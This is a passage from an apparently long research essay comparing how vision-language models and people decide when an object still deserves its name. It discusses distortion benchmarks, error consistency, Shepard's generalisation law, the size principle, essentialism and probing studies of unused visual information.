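People did about as well as the models on the first three distortions, but the models did much better when something covered the object or changed its brightness. Even the weakest level of stickers hid about 66% of the object, and the strongest hid 92%. The average person recognised only about 24% of the photos with stickers, by the guessing formula, and EVA got 53% right. A dog partly hidden by stickers is still a dog, so EVA was using the word correctly when it answered "dog" where people couldn't.

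Many of the distorted photos also still contained information about the object that neither people nor most models used. When Li and colleagues trained one classifier on over 336,000 other photos with the same distortions, its accuracy rose from 51% to 94% on vertical lines and from 25% to 67% on stickers.

A correct label doesn't prove that the model recognised the object. Li and colleagues suspect that some models rely on scraps of background when stickers cover nearly everything. A model that infers a boat from the water around it might wrongly give the same answer if the boat weren't there. Researchers could check this by editing the boat out before adding the stickers.

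The VLMs' wrong answers are also hard to interpret because the prompt required a category even when a model recognised nothing. GPT-4o called one chair, redrawn in vertical lines, a fish, but this is weak evidence that its concept of a fish is too wide. It also described scales that were not in the image, which is a separate problem.

### Failing on the same pictures

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on entirely different pictures. To measure this, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced error consistency in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). It starts from the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and corrects for the agreement we would expect by chance:

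κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two observers are each right about 80% of images. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the expected agreement is 0.68. If they actually agree on 76% of images, then

κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

The two observers each get 20 of 100 images wrong and share 8 of those errors, compared with 4 expected by chance. A κ of 1 would mean that they fail on exactly the same images, and a κ of 0 that they agree no more than chance predicts. κ ignores which wrong answer they give.

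According to Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, two equally accurate observers would have a κ of 0.25 if one copied the other's result on a quarter of the images and responded independently on the rest.

Unequal accuracy limits how high κ can go. On the checkerboard photos, the average person was right 53.1% of the time and EVA 97.2%. Even if that person also got every photo wrong that EVA did, the two would agree on only 55.9% of the photos, compared with 52.9% expected by chance. If κ were calculated over all the photos as one set, it could therefore be no higher than about 0.06.

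Li and colleagues report a κ between people and models of 0 to 0.4 on LAION-C (a figure caption gives 0.15 to 0.45), and conclude that the models use different strategies from people. The models may well do so, but some of the low values could reflect their higher accuracy. Each photo also had only one human response, so we can't tell from the study how often two people would have failed on the same photo.

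The estimates of κ are also noisy. In Klein and colleagues' simulations, the 95% confidence interval is still about 0.2 wide with 400 images. When they added confidence intervals to earlier results, the general difference between people and models held up, but many differences between models did not.

### Measuring difficulty by what people can see

A setting of 5 on a blur filter and 5 on a noise filter needn't be equally hard for people. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put distortions on a common scale by measuring how far each one lowered human accuracy. They reanalysed existing data on 14 types of picture set, with four people for each strength of each distortion. For an accuracy a, they calculated ln(a/(1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%, and then

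difficulty score = (mean on distorted photos − mean on undistorted photos) / standard deviation on undistorted photos

On undistorted photos, the mean was about 2.14, or roughly 90% correct, and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion that reduced everyone to 50% correct would score (0 − 2.14)/0.28, or about −7.6. A more negative score means a harder picture, for any type of distortion.

The scores fell into four groups, from pictures where the distortion had almost no effect to pictures on which people did no better than chance. Xu and colleagues left the hardest group out of their comparison with models because errors are uninformative when nobody can recognise the pictures.

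In the remaining groups, people's errors were more like one another's than like those of almost any of the 31 models. No model came close to the human level on a combined score of error consistency and agreement about wrong answers. The models that Xu and colleagues call VLMs were the most consistently similar to people, but most were versions of CLIP, which matches pictures with text and doesn't answer questions. Among the other models, CNNs were closer to people under mild distortion and vision transformers under severe distortion. The paper's introduction reverses this order, but its results support the order given here. With only four people, there were six pairs to compare, so the figures for any single distortion at one strength are rough.

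Accuracy doesn't show whether people who got a picture wrong saw something else in it or guessed, but comparing their wrong answers can help. If two people both wrongly answer "cat", the picture probably suggested a cat to them, whereas if their wrong answers differ, they were more likely guessing. People shared wrong answers fairly often under mild distortion and less often as the pictures got harder. With severely reduced contrast, they had a strong tendency to get the same pictures wrong, but their wrong answers hardly agreed. We'd expect this from people who couldn't tell what the pictures showed, though the test had no option for saying so.

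Some of the difference between people and models may arise because people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds in the lab experiments behind these data. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the pictures before passing them to a CLIP model and compared its answers with the same human answers as before. The model's error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, halfway to the level found between people. The best amount of blur roughly matched the detail that human vision loses at short exposures, though blurring may also have helped by bringing the model's accuracy closer to people's. Still, a person who misses a dog at 200 milliseconds may only have needed a longer look, and their concept of a dog could be just as broad as the model's.

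### Broken outlines that people can still read

People can also recognise objects better than models when part of the object is hidden. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, reduced photos of 48 everyday objects, such as pans, boots and bananas, to broken outlines made of dots or short lines. Fifty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 12 categories, giving 26,400 trials. The researchers compared these people with 1,038 models. They tested 621 of the models unmodified, and tested all of them with a new output layer trained on 120 broken outlines at each level of fragmentation.

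The curves that the researchers fitted to the results imply roughly these accuracies, where guessing would give 8%:

| | 35% of the fragments | All the fragments |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52% | 83% |
| Models as they were | 11% | 15% |
| Models with a new output layer | 35% | 44% |

Lonnqvist and colleagues say in their summary that models were barely above chance with 35% of the fragments even after this extra training, which is hard to reconcile with their own curve. Without the extra training, most models were close to guessing, but GPT-4o did nearly as well as people. Models trained on more images generally did better.

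When people still recognise a pan and a model doesn't, the model has stopped using the label too early. A model may keep the right label more often than people do when stickers are added, but less often when the outline is broken into dots. Neither result shows how damaged a real pan could be before people or models would stop calling it a pan.

### Hiding an object and changing it

To count a model's wider use of a label as an error, a study must show that the distortion turned the object into something else or took it outside what people mean by the word. Otherwise, people may have failed to use the name only because they couldn't see the object well enough.

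NVRD's noise and pixelation don't pass this test. Tür and colleagues describe them as edits that preserve the object's shape and structure. A coral dome in a very noisy photograph is still the same coral dome, so a model that still calls it a "blomwich" is right. NVRD has no human ratings for these pictures, but low ratings wouldn't have made the model wrong.

A model can give a correct label by guessing. If the noise has removed all trace of the object, a model that gives the picture a 7 has no evidence for its answer except the base image beside it. To test for this, an experimenter could add the same noise to a picture of a different object and ask whether that could be called a "blomwich" too. If the model accepts both pictures equally, its answer doesn't depend on what the noisy picture shows. That would suggest yes-bias or overconfidence, and the remedy would be to let the model answer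 "I can't tell".

The style changes are harder to classify. A crude drawing of a blomwich still depicts one, so people may have given the later drawings low ratings because they couldn't tell what they showed.

Part removal does pass the test, at least for the novel objects. The coral dome stays in view as it loses its legs, and no hidden fact settles whether it is still a blomwich. That depends on how people would use the word, so if most people reject the name and a model accepts it, the model has overgeneralised. The image generator had to leave a visible gap where each part had been, and a viewer could take the gap for damage to the picture and assume that the object was whole. But people who saw it that way would have had little reason to drop the name, and by level 10 the average human rating was below 3.

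## Why a model's boundary might be wider than a person's

People stop using the name "blomwich" sooner than models do as the coral dome loses its legs. Some of this difference may be leniency, if models agree too readily or use only the top of the rating scale. A model may also extend a name to anything that looks similar enough, or draw a different conclusion from a single example than people do. Models may lack beliefs that people have about kinds of things, or may miss the details that make people stop using the name.

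### Names that spread with resemblance

In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a law for how people and animals extend what they have learned about one thing to another. If d is the psychological distance between two things, which grows as they seem less alike, the chance of treating the second like the first is roughly

g(d) = e^(−kd)

The constant k sets how steeply the chance of acceptance falls with distance. When k is 1, the chance is 61% at a distance of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 14% at 2. The curve has no sharp edge, so a boundary is the distance at which the chance drops below a chosen level, such as one half.

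Under this law, a model could have a wider boundary than people because its gradient is shallower or because its representation places the pictures closer together. When k is 1, acceptance falls to one half at a distance of 0.69. Halving k moves that point out to 1.39, and halving every distance instead makes the model accept the same pictures. The formula depends only on the product kd, so ratings don't show whether a wide boundary comes from a shallow gradient or from closer spacing.

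Visual similarity explains some of the results well. Tür and colleagues think that models mainly track it, which would explain why the models' ratings hardly differed between known and novel objects. When models had to say whether two photographs showed the same individual zebra or whale shark, they also accepted look-alikes more often than true matches that looked different.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings rose steeply with CLIP similarity and Molmo-2's hardly rose at all, so no single rule based on CLIP similarity describes both models. However, CLIP's distances aren't necessarily the ones inside either model, and Molmo-2's ratings could still depend on similarity as measured by its own encoder. Gemini's ratings don't confirm Shepard's curve. If distance is one minus similarity, an exponential with k of about 2 fits its two published averages (40% at 0.6 and 90% at 1.0), but so would many other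 curves. At a similarity of 0.8, that exponential predicts a rating of 60% and a straight line predicts 65%, so choosing between them would require precise ratings at intermediate similarities.

With an open model, an experimenter could choose pairs that are equally far apart in the model's representation, some differing in colour and others by a missing part. If the ratings depend only on distance, both groups should be rated the same. If missing parts still lower the ratings more than colour changes do, the model gives them weight beyond their effect on overall resemblance.

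### What one example says about a word's range

Shepard derived his curve by imagining a learner who knows that one thing has some property and has to guess how far the property extends. In 2001 Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths developed this idea into a broader theory, in which the learner considers many possible categories and weighs them by Bayes' rule. If the examples come at random from the category that the word names, then a category h with |h| members has a probability of

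P(h | examples) ∝ P(h) × (1/|h|)ⁿ

where P(h) is how likely the category seemed beforehand and n is the number of examples. Any category that leaves out one of the examples gets a probability of zero. Tenenbaum and Griffiths called the preference for small categories the size principle.

Suppose "dax" could name 10 things with one particular design, 100 things with a similar build or 1,000 things with legs. Each category contains the smaller ones, and all three seem equally likely at first. The learner then sees one dax, which belongs to all three:

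| Possible meaning | Members | Probability if the example came from the category | Probability if the learner only rules out categories that don't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One design | 10 | 90.1% | 33.3% |
| A similar build | 100 | 9.0% | 33.3% |
| Anything with legs | 1,000 | 0.9% | 33.3% |

An object with a similar build but a different design is a dax if the word has either of the two wider meanings. A learner who uses the size principle gives this a probability of 9.9%, while a learner who only rules out categories gives it 67%. Both have seen the same picture and considered the same categories, and they differ only in what they assume about how the example was chosen.

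More examples increase the difference. If the learner sees three daxes of the same design, the size principle lowers the chance from 9.9% to 0.1%, because three such examples would be a strange coincidence if "dax" meant anything with legs. The other learner stays at 67%. Fei Xu and Tenenbaum reported a similar effect in 2007. People who heard a new word for one Dalmatian were fairly willing to use it for other dogs, but those who heard it for three Dalmatians mostly kept it for Dalmatians.

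A VLM that reasoned like the second learner would overgeneralise new words even with perfect vision and no yes-bias. NVRD can't test this explanation because the models always see a single example. The assumption of equal starting probabilities is also unrealistic. Ilievski and colleagues attribute people's success with few examples largely to strong prior knowledge of how the world works. People and models may start with different expectations about what a new noun is likely to mean.

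The second learner may not be making a mistake, either. The size principle is right if someone picks an example to show what a word means. But NVRD's prompt, taken literally, starts with an object and then names it, so the learner can't infer anything about the size of the category from the object. People may apply the size principle anyway because they are used to learning words from someone who already knows them.

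An experiment could show either one coral dome or three nearly identical ones, then ask whether the name applies to the same set of altered domes. People should become stricter after three examples. A model that only rules out categories shouldn't, and neither should one that judges by resemblance, since the altered domes look just as much like the examples as before. To distinguish these two models, the three examples would have to vary. After a striped, a spotted and a chequered blomwich, a model that rules out categories should treat the surface as irrelevant and become more likely to accept one covered in fur, while a model that compares each picture with the nearest example should barely change its answer.

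### Hidden natures or ordinary experience

People rated damaged novel objects about two points lower than damaged known ones, while models' ratings for the two hardly differed. Tür and colleagues find this consistent with psychological essentialism, the theory that people treat a kind of thing as having a hidden nature that makes it what it is, whatever it looks like.

Frank Keil's experiments, published in 1989, are the best-known evidence. In one story, doctors altered a raccoon until it looked like a skunk, and older children insisted that it was still a raccoon. But in another, someone rebuilt a coffeepot as a bird feeder, and the children accepted that it was now a bird feeder. Susan Gelman's *The Essential Child* (2003) argues that such beliefs appear early in childhood and persist into adulthood.

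Essentialism predicts that people should be more permissive than models, so it can't explain why models are more permissive. Someone who thinks that a dog remains a dog however it looks should keep using the name through larger changes than a model that goes by appearance. The theory could at most explain why people were less strict about known objects than about novel ones.

That also has a simpler explanation, which doesn't require people to believe in a hidden nature. People know how much dogs can vary, but they have seen only one coral dome. As in the dax example, they know the size of one category and have to guess the size of the other, and a cautious guess is a small one.

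Essentialism and the experience-based account make different predictions about animals and artefacts. Of NVRD's 30 known objects, 20 are animals (assuming "bat" means the animal) and 10 are artefacts, such as a chair, a corkscrew and a fedora. Essentialism predicts that damaged animals will keep their names better than damaged artefacts, because an artefact has no hidden nature to preserve. If names depend on experience, the ratings should vary with how much the members of each category differ. Chairs come in many designs, whereas most axolotls look much alike, so a damaged chair might keep its name longer than a damaged axolotl.

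The published ratings could provide a rough answer. If known objects make up a quarter of the 800 pairs, there are about 133 pairs with animals and 67 with artefacts. With a standard deviation of 2 in the average ratings, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 0.3 points, so a one-point difference should be detectable. At the last level alone, the standard error would be nearly 0.9, too large to be useful. The comparison would also be a little unfair, because erasing a horse's head and erasing a chair's back aren't equally drastic.

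A new experiment could avoid that problem by using the coral dome for both. Half of the participants would be told that it is a reef animal and half that it is a lamp. Within each half, some would see one dome and others would see five domes with different numbers of legs. If people who think the dome is alive keep the name longer, that supports essentialism. If people who have seen more variety keep it longer, experience matters. Both could be true. The same stories would be worth testing on models, because models have learned from a great deal of text by people who talk about animals as having hidden natures, and the word "animal" alone might change their ratings.

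### Details that never reach the answer

A model may also accept the legless dome because the missing legs have no influence on its answer. The vision encoder may have discarded the information that the legs are missing, in which case no prompt or change to the language model can recover it. Or the encoder may have passed that information on and the language model didn't use it, in which case better training or a better prompt might help.

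These possibilities can produce the same answer, so researchers use probes to look inside the model, as they did with the five-legged animals. More recently, they have studied ordinary questions and comparisons between pictures.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often VLMs answer wrongly despite having encoded the right answer. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in over 6,000 photographs. Suppose a traffic light is red and the model answers "green". Their probe takes the parts of the model's representation that correspond to the traffic light and checks, layer by layer, whether they point to "red" more strongly than to other colour words. The image comes before the question in the prompt, so these parts can contain only information from the image.

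By this measure, the evidence was there in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. A probe can succeed for the wrong reasons, so the researchers also calculated a lower limit by making the object harder to see, for example by blurring it:

lower limit = 1 − (share of errors where the probe finds nothing) / (the same share after blurring)

For LLaVA, the probe found nothing in 15.6% of errors. If that rose to 69% after blurring, the lower limit would be about 77%, close to the 77.5% that Veikherman and colleagues report. Their limit for Qwen is 61.0%. They also increased the models' attention to the object, which corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it hadn't. This result is useful support because it doesn't depend only on what a probe can detect. But the probe works by detecting the names of colours, materials and shapes, and no common word describes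 a coral dome with its third leg missing.

The task in NVRD also requires a comparison. Most open VLMs encode each picture separately, so the language model has to do the comparing. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) studied this step by marking a shape in one picture and asking which of four shapes in a second picture matched it. All the shapes in the second picture were exact copies of shapes in the first. When the shapes were meaningless squiggles, Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 41% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. A probe at the point where the model produces its answer got 64% right. The model had therefore made part of the comparison but not used the result.

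The result was different for real photographs, where the model had to match a part of one object, such as a bicycle's pedal, with the same part of another. Directly comparing the relevant regions inside the language model scored about 16 points higher than the probe at the answer. The model's representation of the pictures contained the information, but the comparison was weak and its result did not reach the answer.

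Zhang then trained 32 of the language model's attention heads, the components that let one part of the input draw on another. This changed about 0.02% of the model's parameters and left the vision encoder unchanged, yet accuracy on the photographs rose from 43.0% to 71.2%. Training randomly chosen heads in the same layers instead raised it to 67.7%. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that the encoder had kept the necessary details than that these particular heads caused the errors.

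It is less clear whether models have special trouble with details that have no name. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, argue that VLMs turn visual details into words and compare the words. Qwen3-VL-2B matched squiggles correctly 29.0% of the time, while comparing its internal representations directly gave 74.2% accuracy. Teaching it an arbitrary name for each squiggle raised its accuracy to between 62.8% and 86.0%, depending on the kind of name. Training it on the matching task raised its accuracy on new squiggles to 98.7% and also worked for mazes, which it had not been trained on. The model could evidently learn to compare shapes without naming them.

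If unnamed details are hard for a model to use, its boundaries should be widest for novel objects, which is where models exceeded people most in NVRD. But Zhang points out that the direct comparison in *VLMs Need Words* uses regions marked by the researchers, whereas the model has to find them. When the probe was given only the model's input, the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's differed by less than three points between squiggles and nameable shapes. Names raised both accuracies. This weakens the claim that the gap is specific to unnamed things, but models in both studies were still better at matching things that have names.

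*How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) reports a similar result for pictures and text that contradict each other. Probes could still recover what each contained, so a failure to encode them didn't explain the models' errors.

The language model can also affect where a vision-language model (VLM) switches from one name to another. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, had VLMs name 957 colour samples 100 times each. GLM-4.1V called a wide range of samples "blue", while Qwen2.5 divided them into "blue", "light blue" and "dark blue". In the InternVL family, models with the same image encoder but different sizes of language model chose different colour names. As with the chair and the blomwich, though, a model that answers "light blue" might still accept "blue" for the same sample.

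The encoder may still be partly responsible. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes experiments in which changing the encoder's training objective improved spatial reasoning in versions of LLaVA but didn't solve the problem. It also notes that information can be easy to recover with one kind of probe and difficult with another, so a failed probe doesn't prove that the detail has been lost.

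The design used in *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) would work well for the coral dome. The paper compared VLMs' answers with probes at three points: the vision encoder, the layer that connects it to the language model, and the language model's output. If a probe detects the missing leg at the encoder but not after the connecting layer, that layer has probably lost the information. If probes detect it at all three points and the rating stays at 7, the model has the information but it doesn't affect the rating. The intact domes should go through the image generator too, so that the probe can't rely on traces of editing.

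### What ratings can reveal about a representation

Ratings are better evidence that a model has information than that it lacks it. If a model reliably rates a dome lower when a leg is missing, information about the missing leg must have affected the rating. The models in NVRD did lower their ratings slightly after the first change to an object's parts, so their encoders can't have discarded all such changes. But if a model rates the damaged dome 7, information about the missing leg may be absent from the encoder's output, present but unused, or used but given little weight. The model has a wide concept in the ordinary sense only in the last case.

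Further experiments could separate the explanations in the pairs not covered so far:

| Possible explanations | Experiment | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance or unused details | Ask the model what has changed before it rates the pictures | If it names the missing leg and still answers 6, it hasn't overlooked the leg |
| A broad guess from one example or unused details | Tell the model that every blomwich has four legs | A model that had guessed too broadly should become stricter, but one that can't use the number of legs shouldn't |
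| Resemblance or essentialism | Show the same picture as an altered retriever or as another animal that happens to look like one | The story should matter to anyone who believes in hidden natures, but not to a model that goes by looks |
| A guess from few examples or essentialism | Vary the number of identical domes, and whether the caption calls them animals or lamps | The number should matter for the first explanation and the caption for the second |
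| Essentialism or unused details | List the missing parts for the model | If unused details cause the gap, the model's ratings should move towards people's for novel objects as well as known ones |

The results may well differ between models, and more than one explanation could hold for the same model. For instance, a model could fail to detect small changes and also generalise too broadly across the changes it does detect.

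To find a boundary inside a representation, researchers also have to change the representation and see whether the answer changes. With an open model, they could look for the internal difference between domes it accepts and domes it rejects, then edit one into the other. Zhang tried something similar with the matching task, removing or amplifying the signal that the probe had read. The model's accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, so it wasn't using that signal for its answers, even though the probe could often read the right answer from it. Similarly, a probe might find the human boundary of "blomwich" inside a VLM that never uses that boundary.
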